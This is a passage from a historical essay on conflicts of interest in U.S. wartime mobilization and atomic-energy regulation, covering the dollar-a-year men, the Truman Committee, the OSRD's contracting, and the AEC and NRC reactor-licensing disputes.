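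Ryan came under suspicion too, on much weaker grounds. He was president of the Anaconda Copper Company and a director of the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul railroad. His service needed spruce for aircraft frames and paid $4 million for a forty-mile rail line into a remote forest in Washington State, about six times the usual prewar cost per mile. The line joined the Milwaukee road, which would be the only likely buyer after the war. Local lumbermen thought they had uncovered a fraud, but Brandes found the charge groundless. The Army had wanted the line finished quickly, and crews had to build it through a rainy winter. In both cases an official's decision was convenient for a company he was tied to, so an investigator could not have determined from that alone which of the two men had done something wrong.

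Some historians put less weight on money. Cuff (1967), in *A "Dollar-a-Year Man" in Government*, studied George Peek, a farm-equipment executive who served on the War Industries Board, and concluded that business and government had each learned from the other. That fits how the board worked, though it is hard to tell whether government officials learned how factories worked or adopted the manufacturers' goals.

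### The executives return, 1940–1942

President Franklin Roosevelt rebuilt the system in stages. In 1940 he appointed a seven-member Advisory Commission and deliberately gave it no chairman. He then created the Office of Production Management (OPM) and, in the summer of 1941, a board to set priorities for scarce materials. The War Production Board later replaced them. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, had by then been in Washington for more than a year. Sears had lent him to the Treasury in 1940 to oversee purchasing.

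He had seen the kind of problem people with business experience could fix. Gropman's example is the Douglas aircraft company, which in 1940 was making seven variations of one airplane for seven customers. Government agencies were also bidding against each other for the same supplies, which raised prices.

By the start of 1942 several hundred people at the OPM were serving for a dollar a year or for nothing. The main safeguard was a rule that kept a man away from decisions that directly affected his own company. He could still work on decisions about his industry, since his knowledge of it was the reason for hiring him. A man from a refrigerator company could help decide when the country would stop making refrigerators, as long as the order covered every manufacturer. That decision could still be worth a great deal to his employer.

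The Truman Committee was the main outside check on these men. The Senate set it up on March 1, 1941, with seven members and a budget of $15,000. Harry Truman, a former small businessman, had complained in a speech three weeks earlier that defense contracts were making "the big men bigger". According to *A New "Truman" Committee* (2006), a partisan House report that argued for creating a similar committee, the Truman Committee found that 66 firms whose officials had served for a dollar a year received almost $3 billion in Army and Navy contracts between June 1940 and April 1941.

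The figure is less damning than it looks. Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020) quotes the War Production Board's historians, who found that the Army and Navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts in the first seven of those eleven months. The 66 firms therefore got at most about 27 percent of the eleven-month total. In the same seven months, 100 companies took 86.4 percent of the contracts by value. If the 66 had been typical members of that group, they would have taken about 57 percent. The two figures come from separate counts, and they don't show what any firm would have received without an executive in Washington. Still, many companies seem to have lent executives without becoming giant contractors.

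### Truman against Nelson

The committee published its first full account of the defense program in mid-January 1942, the same week that Roosevelt chose Nelson. It argued that a company that lent an executive gained "less tangible, but perhaps even more important benefits" than orders steered its way, because dollar-a-year men had to approve all important contracts, which therefore had to fit their ideas about business.

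Glotzer (1942), in *The Truman and Vinson Reports*, reprinted long extracts in a socialist journal. They attribute a whole set of beliefs to the borrowed executives:

- Only companies of the size and type they came from could handle defense work, and there was no time to consider small ones.
- Large companies should not have to subcontract items that they could make profitably themselves.
- Producers of strategic materials should not have to add capacity, even at public expense, if it might hurt their profits after the war.
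- Large companies should be able to keep their existing plants on civilian work and have the government pay for additional ones to make arms.

The committee said the dollar-a-year men "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached as managers". This explains their decisions by their outlook, and every item on the list favors a class of companies. According to Glotzer, newspapers complained at the time that the committee should have named names.

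Yet the committee's remedy was about pay. It wanted the men to cut ties with their companies and work on a government salary. Howe (1942) saw the difficulty within days in *What the Truman Report Revealed*. He was a young Trotskyist writing in a party newspaper who wanted to abolish private ownership, so he had no wish to see the reform succeed, but he had a point. An executive who resigned would still hold the same opinions, and he would still be dealing with the class of clients by whom, in the committee's words, such men "naturally expect to be employed in the future".

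Nelson answered before the committee at the end of January. According to the Truman Library, he complained that it was hampering him by scaring off businessmen he badly needed. Glotzer reports that Nelson called these men irreplaceable and would not ask them to give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000 a year. They had mortgages and school fees to match incomes several times that size. Nelson promised to reserve these appointments for people of unusual ability whom he couldn't get on a salary, and to keep them off decisions that directly affected their own companies.

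Time found it hopeful that the fight was finally in the open after a year of unresolved quarrels at the OPM. But Truman gave way almost at once. He told Nelson that the committee still disliked leaving purchasing to men with such ties. Still, he said, one person had to run war production in his own way and answer for the overall results, so the committee would support him even where it disagreed.

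He had good reasons for this. Divided authority was one of the committee's main complaints about the OPM, so it could hardly welcome a single chief and then choose his staff for him. The country had also been at war for less than two months. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* recounts that critics in Congress and the White House had called for the committee to close after Pearl Harbor. If the public had blamed him for holding up tanks, he would not have kept it open for long. Nelson kept his men and the companies went on paying them, so nobody could see whether the same men would have decided differently on a government salary.

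### Converting the factories, and the Guthrie affair

The dispute soon turned to how quickly factories stopped making consumer goods. In March 1942 Robert Guthrie, a senior official in the War Production Board's industry branches, resigned and accused dollar-a-year men of delaying their own industries' conversion to war production. He mainly blamed his superior, Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, a large maker of radios and refrigerators. Carmakers had stopped building civilian cars in February, but factories kept making radios and refrigerators into the spring.

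Truman's committee investigated and reported in June. It largely sided with Guthrie about the delays and suggested that the executives' "subconscious gravitation to their own industries" had held back war production. The wording fits the committee's January theory and again refers to industries, not companies. The committee didn't claim that Reed had done General Electric a favor.

Carmakers could profit by delaying conversion to war production. According to the committee's figures, as Glotzer gives them, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors made combined profits of $430.6 million in the first nine months of 1941, compared with $296.1 million in the same months of 1939. That is about $48 million a month, some of it from defense work. A carmaker that converted would lose civilian sales immediately and have to wait for its payments on tanks and engines. A borrowed executive who kept his company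 salary therefore had some reason to favor even a month's delay. But every other manager in the industry had the same reason, and the companies could make their case to Washington without having their own executives in government.

The car industry shows how hard it is to attribute a delay to the dollar-a-year men. In December 1940 Walter Reuther of the auto workers' union proposed making 500 planes a day in idle car plants. The companies replied that little of their machinery could make aircraft parts, and the government never adopted the plan. Knudsen, the head of the OPM, came from General Motors, and his critics concluded that his ties to the company had influenced the decision. After Pearl Harbor, officials halved the car quota for January 1942, but on January 5 they restored it to 204,848, even though the Army wanted the steel.

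Leon Henderson, the economist who announced this apparent favor to Detroit, had spent much of 1941 pressing for deeper cuts in car production than Knudsen's office wanted. *Victory* (1942), the official weekly bulletin of the Office for Emergency Management, gave as the reason that manufacturers had already made parts that would otherwise go to waste. If Henderson found that convincing, a car executive could have agreed with him without thinking of his own salary.

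The government also tried to balance the committee that planned the industry's conversion by appointing three executives, including Edsel Ford and Charles Wilson of General Motors, and three union leaders, including Reuther. The chairman, who represented the OPM, was Cyrus Ching, a vice president of U.S. Rubber.

### The Korean War and the WOCs

In 1950 Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gave the president powers over materials and production for the Korean War and provided for the unpaid WOCs. President Truman, who had been the best-known critic of such appointments eight years earlier, issued the order that loosened the conflict-of-interest rules for WOCs.

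The WOCs stayed after the war ended in July 1953. That October the Commerce Department set up the Business and Defense Services Administration (BDSA), with about two dozen divisions, each covering one industry. Executives on leave from companies in that industry ran many of the divisions, usually for about six months each. The agency still did some defense work, such as planning for a future mobilization, but it also gave business a friendly office inside the government after the emergency that had excused the arrangement was over.

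Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and its antitrust subcommittee, opened an inquiry in 1955. His concerns included antitrust violations as well as contracts. When an industry division brings competitors together to discuss supply and future plans, they may make illegal agreements at a meeting chaired by a government official. If that official is on leave from one of the companies, the government may have no one there to represent its interests. Celler's subcommittee reported in April 1956 that Commerce officials had all but abdicated their responsibility, and that many of their actions were automatic approvals of what business had already decided.

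Congress had tightened the law in August 1955, while the inquiry was under way. Under the amended act, full-time, salaried staff were to do the work as far as possible. On policy matters, a WOC appointee could only advise a salaried official, who had to make the decision. The government had to publish each appointment and the appointee's private employer in the Federal Register. The appointee had to list the companies in which he was an officer or director or held a financial interest, and update the list every six months. The chairman of the Civil Service Commission had to review the appointments regularly and report to Congress.

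Disclosure did not change an executive's opinions, and a salaried official who knew little about the industry might still sign whatever his WOC adviser gave him. But it let reporters, rival companies and congressional staff see which companies the advisers worked for. In the Second World War, the country had depended on a Senate committee to find that out.

One WOC, Adolphe Wenzell, was a vice president of the investment bank First Boston, which kept paying him while he advised the Budget Bureau without a government salary. In 1954 he helped with negotiations on the Dixon-Yates contract for a power plant, and First Boston then arranged the plant's financing. The government canceled the contract in 1955, and the power company sued for its costs, winning about $1.9 million in a lower court. In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that Wenzell's position had violated a conflict-of-interest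 law and that the government didn't have to honor the contract.

The Court did not require proof that Wenzell had been corrupt or that the public had lost money, because the law was meant to keep officials out of tempting situations. This is a sensible way to write a criminal law, but it makes a conviction or a canceled contract poor evidence on whether pay changes decisions, because a court can find that an official broke the rule without asking what he would have done on a government salary.

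### Output, delay and contracts

Nelson's supporters could point to American wartime production. According to Gropman, about 3,100 aircraft were built in 1937 and about thirty times as many in 1944. Carmakers turned out 4.7 million cars in 1937 and virtually none in 1942, and machine tool production grew more than sixfold during the war. Executives on company pay held many of the posts that directed this effort, so the arrangement at least did not prevent a large increase in output.

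The dollar-a-year arrangement may still have slowed mobilization. According to *Industrial Mobilization*, a military history, five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, and even the late-1943 peak in production could have been higher. But most standard accounts blame the slow start on the War Production Board's lack of authority and faulty methods, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) note in *The Paradox of Planning*.

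The armed forces also gave the planners badly wrong estimates. Gropman reports that the military's planning board put the copper needs of a four-million-man army at 25,000 tons for the first two years, when the real requirement was nearly a million tons. Given that estimate, even an official with no stake in the outcome would have seen little reason to take copper away from refrigerators. The borrowed executives may have lengthened the delay, but nobody has shown by how much.

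Favoritism in contracts should be easier to test for, since contracts leave records. In *World War II prime defence contractors*, Kaen (2011) asked whether the big contractors were favored. Between 1940 and 1944 the government placed $175 billion in prime contracts with corporations, two-thirds of it with 100 companies. If those companies got unusually good terms, investors should have noticed and bid up their shares. Kaen compared the contractors' stock returns from 1938 to 1950 with those of the market and of other firms in the same industries. He found little evidence of favoritism.

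The result is evidence against large favors to particular companies, but investors may have expected high wartime taxes to take back any gains. Comparing companies within an industry would also miss a favor to the whole industry, such as letting it make refrigerators for three more months, which was the kind of favor Guthrie complained about.

In *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2018), Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf studied which states received war contracts. A state's industrial capacity in 1939, particularly its capacity to build aircraft, strongly predicted its contracts, while its importance in the 1944 presidential election was at best a weak predictor. Like Kaen, they did not compare companies that lent executives with similar companies that didn't.

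The War Production Board's historians traced the concentration of contracts to Army and Navy purchasing officers, who were not on loan from companies. These officers had learned from past investigations that they would be held personally responsible if a contract failed, and they thought a big firm was more likely to deliver on time. I think this explanation weakens the pay theory more than either statistical study does, because a major who feared blame and had no stake in General Motors would choose it for the same reason as a former General Motors executive. Truman's committee threatened officials with blame for failed contracts, which may have pushed them further toward the large companies it wanted to restrain.

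Paul Koistinen, whose work on the war economy Gropman discusses, argues that industry dominated the agencies and that the dollar-a-year men's decisions reflected their firms' attitudes. Gropman concedes that giant corporations got most of the contracts but asks where else the government could have turned in an emergency. This is a stronger reply to the criticism about contracts than to the criticism about conversion, because the big companies were the ones that had to stop making cars.

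Some policies that suited business came from elected officials, not borrowed executives. The Truman report said the executives' views showed in matters such as taxes and the write-off of new plants. But Brandes notes that Roosevelt told the Treasury in November 1939 to work out faster write-offs for defense factories, months before the new wave of executives arrived. Walter George, a senator from Georgia, home of Coca-Cola, kept a ceiling on credits out of the 1940 excess profits tax, which saved the company at least $7.6 million.

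### How to tell pay from outlook

To find out whether pay changed decisions, a researcher would have to compare officials who differed in little but their pay. The three proposed explanations (the salary, the hope of returning to the former employer, and a shared outlook) predict different decisions for different men.

| Official | Lenient if pay matters? | Lenient if hope of return matters? | Lenient if outlook matters? |
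|---|---|---|---|
| Executive on leave, company still pays him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive who resigned but hopes to go back | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retired executive with no plans to return | No | No | Yes |
| Career official who never worked in industry | No | No | Less likely |

Nearly all the complaints were about men in the first row, where the explanations can't be separated. The retired executive is the most useful case because, if he was as slow to convert his old industry as the man on leave, stopping company salaries would not have sped up conversion. If the career official was just as slow, the cause was probably a problem they all faced, such as bad estimates or half-finished cars.

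For contracts, one could compare companies before and after they lent an executive. Suppose a company's share of its industry's orders rises from 10 to 14 percent after it lends an executive it keeps paying, while the share of similar companies that lent nobody rises from 10 to 11 percent. The first company gained three percentage points more. If companies whose executives had resigned before joining the government also gained three points more than those that lent nobody, the continuing salary wasn't the reason. If they gained no more than those companies, the salary might have been the reason.

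Even that wouldn't settle the question, because the government recruited from companies it already expected to buy from. A better comparison would be within a single company, between orders its own man could influence and orders other officials handled. Pay should affect only the first kind. On present evidence, I would guess that outlook and circumstances explain more of the wartime record than salaries do. The best-documented favor to a particular company, Deeds's, came from stock. But Nelson's men were never put on government salaries as a group, so this guess is untested.

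### Investigators from outside

Investigators of First World War contracts mostly worked after the fact, and Congress was still holding hearings on aircraft in the 1930s. Truman's committee started nine months before Pearl Harbor, early enough to change things while they still mattered. It visited nine Army camps and found one where the cost had reached more than ten times the original $125,000 estimate, after which the Army revised how it awarded contracts. The committee could not dismiss anyone and did not get its way on the dollar-a-year men, but it made Nelson defend them in public and returned to the subject in June, when Guthrie's complaint gave it a specific case.

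An outside investigator also needs to know the business. After the First World War, a House committee asked an experienced Chicago estimator what Camp Grant, an Army training camp in Illinois, should have cost. He said $8.8 million, against the $12.9 million spent. According to Brandes, the contractors then showed that he had left out a 1,000-foot bridge, sixty miles of underground pipe and a rifle range.

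Truman's staff got better information from people who worked in the plants. Truman asked the public on the radio for facts about waste and cheating, and thousands wrote in. An Army inspector at Wright Aeronautical described protesting about rough engine bearings and being told that one couldn't be too choosy in wartime. Employees there said managers deliberately mislaid the paperwork on bad parts. Some Army officials called such letters to elected officials "insubordination".

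## Can the people who built a technology regulate it? Wartime scientists and atomic energy

Most of the dollar-a-year men went back to their companies when the war ended. Many of the scientists stayed closer to the government because few other people understood atomic energy, one of the technologies they had created. In 1946 Congress set up a permanent agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which drew its advisers and much of its staff from the wartime laboratories. In 1954 Congress also gave the commission the job of licensing private reactors, so the people who had built the technology now had to help decide when it was safe enough to use.

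### A research agency run by its contractors

On June 12, 1940, Vannevar Bush, who ran the private Carnegie Institution of Washington, took a one-page plan to President Roosevelt. He had the backing of Karl Compton, the president of MIT, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. Two weeks later Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman and the other three as members. The remaining members were Caltech physicist Richard Tolman, the Commissioner of Patents, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy.

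Conant had expected the government to build its own laboratories and staff them with scientists in uniform, as it had in the First World War. Bush told him they would write contracts with universities and companies instead. In 1941 Roosevelt placed the committee inside the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush directed and which also covered military medicine.

The OSRD could start projects quickly because its contracts specified very little. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022) describes how a specialist section drafted a project and suggested who should do it. The committee voted at its weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Work usually began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contractor promised to study a problem and report by a certain date, and chose its own methods. Many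 contracts ran for only about six months, on the understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work was going well.

Bush later explained to a senator that research contracts could not go out to competitive bidding, because nobody knew what the research would find or what it would cost. People who knew the field therefore chose the contractors, and most of them worked for universities or companies that wanted contracts. By October 1941, OSRD research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, so an agency would have had trouble finding a disinterested physicist to review its choices.

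Some of the staff also served without compensation, the same legal status as executives who worked in government during the Korean War. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, puts the wartime peak at about 1,000 paid employees and 400 unpaid staff.

### Half the money went to four members' institutions

The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* reported in March 1944 that 205 industrial organizations and 124 academic institutions were taking part. But Gross and Sampat compiled the OSRD's contracts from the National Archives and found that ten universities received 61.5 percent of the money and ten companies another 12.5 percent. Ten states received about 94 percent of the NDRC's contract money, and Massachusetts alone received a third.

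The first four rows of the table match the NDRC's academic and industrial members with their institutions. The last column leaves out two very large laboratories, MIT's for radar and Caltech's for rockets, which received 94 and 95 percent of their universities' money.

| Member | Institution | Contracts | Share of all contracts | Share without the two laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% | 2.2% |
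| Tolman | Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Conant | Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Jewett | Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer | $15.2 million | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Together | | $227.7 million | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Almost half of the money therefore went to institutions with a member on the founding committee. Most of that share came from two decisions about where to put a laboratory. The radar laboratory fell under the division that Compton headed, but it employed over 4,000 people at its peak and drew scientists from all over the country, so MIT was partly a host. Some scientists still resented the arrangement. Jewett told Bush he had overheard scientists on a train calling MIT's allocation "immoral". Bush suggested renaming the laboratory the American University Laboratory.

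These figures can't show whether the committee played favorites. MIT, Caltech and Harvard were among the strongest scientific universities in the country, and a panel with no ties to them might well have chosen them too. The committee openly put speed ahead of fairness, preferring institutions that needed the fewest new people and buildings, and its members expected criticism for this.

The armed forces tested the radar sets and fuzes, which provided a check independent of ethics rules. A radar set that didn't find aircraft was no use to them, whoever had built it, so a bad choice of contractor would eventually have become obvious.

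### The OSRD's conflict rules

Irvin Stewart, who ran the business side of the OSRD, described its safeguards in its official administrative history in 1948. The main one was to separate technical from financial control of each contract. A scientific officer from the NDRC directed the research, while a contracting officer from Stewart's office handled the legal and financial terms. Contractors were supposed to break even on research. To cover overhead, the OSRD paid universities an extra amount equal to 50 percent of the salaries on a contract, and companies 100 percent.

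Auditors then checked the largest contractors. By November 1945 they had found that about 51 percent of them had received too much for overhead, mostly because the standard formula allowed too much for fast-growing projects. The OSRD got the money back or reduced later payments. Compton had already voluntarily cut the overhead rate for MIT's radar laboratory from 50 percent to 10 percent by 1944, though Owens notes that MIT kept the higher rate on its smaller contracts.

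Patents caused a harder argument. At first the NDRC wanted to decide alone who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign because they did not want to lose the rights to inventions that grew out of years of their own work. The NDRC gave way and let companies patent what they invented, while the government kept a free license for military use. On the big university programs, such as radar, the government usually took the patents. Owens thinks the worst patent dispute may have been with Raytheon, which Bush had helped to found, so Bush's connection to a company didn't guarantee an easy negotiation.

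All of these rules limited what a contractor could gain from a contract, but they had much less effect on who got it. The criminal law of the time addressed the choice of contractor by barring people with an interest in a company from acting for the government in business with it. The OSRD applied such conflict-of-interest rules loosely early in the war. When it tightened them, it had to remove some of its most knowledgeable division members because they worked for contractors.

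John Burchard, another of the agency's official historians, doubted that the OSRD "could have functioned at all" if it had started with the strict rules. He thought any successor would have to let such people serve without the risk of prosecution. The OSRD kept going after it lost them, but by then its laboratories were running and it had made its main choices. Gross and Sampat also warn that the people who wrote its history had their own plans for postwar science, and Burchard and Stewart had both helped to run the organization they were judging.

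Medical research had a more formal process. Laboratories sent in proposals, and more than thirty committees of the National Research Council gave each one a letter grade. The council was part of the National Academy of Sciences, which Jewett headed and which was also an OSRD contractor. According to the National Academies' own history, Jewett welcomed the Academy's larger role and suggested that it might continue to combine giving advice with managing research contracts.

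### Kilgore's complaint and Owens's

Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia senator who had served on the Truman Committee, said the OSRD favored "big business and a handful of universities". He wanted a peacetime science agency that would spread its money more widely and keep publicly funded inventions in public hands. Bush wanted scientists to run it. In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's idea, under which a board of part-time members would have controlled the agency and chosen its director. Truman, by then president, vetoed it because private citizens would have been in charge of public money. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 and gave the president the power to appoint its director.

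Owens makes a different criticism, arguing that Bush wanted civilians to keep overall control of military research after the war but made this impossible by his own methods. The OSRD had planned centrally but left the work to outside institutions, each with its own military contacts. When the OSRD closed, those relationships continued. By the beginning of 1946 the armed services had taken over about a quarter of its late-war program, and two-thirds of that share went to the Navy. Bush had warned a few weeks earlier against an "uncoordinated scramble between services".

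On this account, oversight could fail without favoritism, because universities and military offices had learned to deal with each other directly and a central civilian body had little to offer them. Owens compares the OSRD with the War Industries Board of 1918, which also relied on private elites and tried to keep politicians at a distance. He thinks the OSRD did better because it started a year and a half before America entered the war and could sign contracts itself.

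### From the bomb to the licensing office

The OSRD supported research on atomic fission until the Army took over the project in 1943. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian commissioners, replaced the Army at the start of 1947. Its first general manager was Carroll Wilson, who had been Bush's closest assistant at the OSRD. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired its General Advisory Committee. The committee's members included Conant, Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, and Lee DuBridge, who had run the radar laboratory at MIT.

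The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers were willing to oppose the weapons program. In October 1949 they unanimously opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them three months later. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists could see that they might also be punished for disagreeing.

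Until 1954 the government owned every American reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors under license. Congress required the AEC both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's reactors. Some government institutes that now test AI models have a similar double role.

Congress was also lenient about the advisers' outside jobs. The 1954 act exempted them from parts of the criminal conflict-of-interest law, though not from its limits on taking pay for matters that directly involved the commission. In 1959 Congress lifted those limits for pay from nonprofit educational institutions, according to a note in CustomsMobile's copy of the U.S. Code. A professor could then advise the AEC while a university paid him for work on the AEC's business.

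### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked the AEC for permission to build a reactor named after Fermi on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more fuel than it used. If an ordinary reactor loses its cooling water, the chain reaction slows down, but in a fast reactor melted fuel can slump into a denser mass and speed the reaction up, possibly enough to cause an explosion. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months before the application, and nobody yet fully understood why it had been unstable.

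The AEC sent the plan to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of experts from universities, laboratories and companies. Its chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, worked for the chemical company Monsanto. In June the panel reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It wanted more experiments first.

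The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker, had already said he would attend the groundbreaking. The commission kept the panel's letter private, but one commissioner, Thomas Murray, told members of Congress about it. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked for a copy. The AEC would hand it over only if he kept it confidential, and he refused. In early August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit, with Murray against.

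The commissioners argued, reasonably, that they had only given permission to build, and that the company would need a second license before it could run the reactor. They said that if the experiments went badly, the owners would lose their money and the public would be no worse off. Critics replied that an agency with a duty to promote reactors would find it very hard to turn down a finished one. Three unions, including Walter Reuther's auto workers, challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC by seven votes to two. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called the AEC's interpretation a "light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

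The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor ran again before it closed in 1972. The panel had objected to approving a poorly understood design so near a large city, and the accident made that objection look sensible. It did not quite prove the panel right, because a blocked channel was not the panel's main worry.

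Congress responded to the dispute in 1957, long before the accident. It made the advisory panel permanent by law, and it required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on reactor applications and hold public hearings on them.

### The core cooling hearings

By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors. If one of these lost its cooling water, the fuel would stay hot enough to melt even after the chain reaction stopped, and might break through the concrete and steel containment building. Engineers could no longer count on the building to hold, so safety came to depend on emergency systems that would flood the core with water within a minute or so. Nobody had tested such a system on a full-size reactor, and the companies and the AEC relied on computer models.

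In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor, and most of the water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. Because it was much smaller and simpler than a real reactor, the test did not show that real systems would fail, but it did show that the computer models had missed something important. In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules that let licensing continue. Two of its senior technical staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against the rules because they thought nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough.

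The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at MIT, attacked the interim rules, and the AEC agreed to hold hearings. The hearings ran from January 1972 to the summer of 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, a young economist, led the group's case. Neither had worked in the reactor industry, but much of their best material came from people who had. Internal documents revealed the disagreement among the AEC's staff. Philip Rittenhouse, an engineer at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, testified about his doubts and, under questioning, named colleagues who shared them.

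Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had worked on reactors since the Manhattan Project and held an early patent on the type that most utilities were buying. In 1972 he wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with large experiments. He lost his post soon afterwards. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who strongly supported nuclear power, had told him that if he was worried about safety, it might be time to leave the field.

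The hearings also showed how the AEC's double mandate affected its budget. Milton Shaw, who ran the division that developed reactors, also controlled the money for research on reactor safety, and his priority was the breeder program. Staff at the laboratories complained that he cut safety projects and discouraged them from talking to the licensing staff about problems. In 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, gave safety research its own division, and Shaw resigned.

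The final rules, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and put stricter limits on the calculations. Manufacturers switched to thinner fuel rods, which run cooler. In 1978 researchers tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor in Idaho, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. Regulators loosened the rules on calculations in 1988.

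The companies were therefore roughly right that the systems would work, but, as the critics said, nobody could have known this in 1971, when the AEC was issuing licenses as if it knew.

### The people, the mandate or the secrecy

The record makes it hard to blame the insiders as a group. McCullough's panel, Rosen, Colmar and Weinberg all came from the nuclear field, and they identified the problems because they knew the field. Willard Libby, who voted for the Fermi permit, was a Manhattan Project chemist, but Strauss, the permit's most visible supporter, was not a scientist. Murray, an engineer and businessman, also wanted the government to take a larger part in building reactors, so his dissent may not have been about safety alone. Those who objected were mostly advisers or specialists, while those who overruled them were responsible for the program's success.

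This defense of insiders has a weakness, which is that historians hear about the engineers who spoke up, while those who kept their doubts to themselves left few records. For every engineer who spoke up, as Rosen did, there may have been several colleagues who decided that the system was probably fine, and nobody can count them.

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) secrecy also did harm. In 1964 and 1965, the AEC had scientists update an old study of the worst possible reactor accident, and they found that it might contaminate an area as large as Pennsylvania. The AEC did not publish the results until 1973, when a lawyer threatened to sue for them. The update contained no bomb designs, and the AEC more likely withheld it for fear of the public reaction than to protect military secrets.

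Congress and the AEC changed the system in stages, which gives a rough way to compare the explanations.

| Year | What changed | What stayed the same | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Safety panel's reports and licensing hearings became public | Both duties, most of the staff | The Fermi permit survived; licensing continued |
| 1961 | Licensing staff stopped reporting to the general manager, who ran the promotional programs | The commissioners and both of their duties | Safety research stayed under the reactor developers |
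| 1972–73 | Outsiders questioned AEC experts at length, with access to internal documents | Both duties, most of the staff | Stricter cooling rules; a separate division for safety research |
| 1975 | A new agency took over licensing, with no duty to promote | Most of the licensing staff | Investigators still found promotional attitudes in 1979 |

The 1972–73 hearings produced quick, specific changes while the mandate and most of the staff stayed the same. Publishing the panel's reports in 1957 had done much less, perhaps because few outsiders could use them until Kendall and Ford could question the people who knew the details. The comparison suggests an order of importance but does not prove one, because it covers only four events and the environmental movement was growing at the same time.

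### Did the split cure the problem?

In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Its research and promotional work went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975 and had no duty to help the industry grow. Most of its staff came from the AEC's licensing side, and its first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner.

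On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young man. The commission concluded that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), more than four years after Congress had separated regulation from promotion. It also concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

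Insiders had foreseen this accident too. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water too soon. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in early 1978 that this could uncover a core. The company did not pass the warning on to the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse for months before he got a meeting with two commissioners, six days before Three Mile Island. Both the company and the regulator had staff who understood the problem, but neither had acted on their warnings.

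The NRC could be tough. Two weeks before the accident it had ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the calculations of how their pipes would behave in an earthquake. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. But later that year a House subcommittee published a report with "NRC Coziness with Industry" in its title.

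Davis-Besse had trouble again in 2001, when the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was due in large part to concern about the company's costs.

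This looks much like the AEC's behavior, even though the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. One explanation is the shared outlook that Kwak describes in bank regulators. Another is that any regulator hesitates to impose a large, certain cost on a company to prevent an accident that will probably not happen. That hesitation would remain even if the NRC had hired nobody from the industry or the AEC.

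The split made Ray's 1973 reform harder to reverse, because reactor developers and regulators now worked for different agencies. It may also have prevented worse decisions that nobody can observe. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but better operator training and the safety institute that the industry set up after Three Mile Island also contributed to that record.

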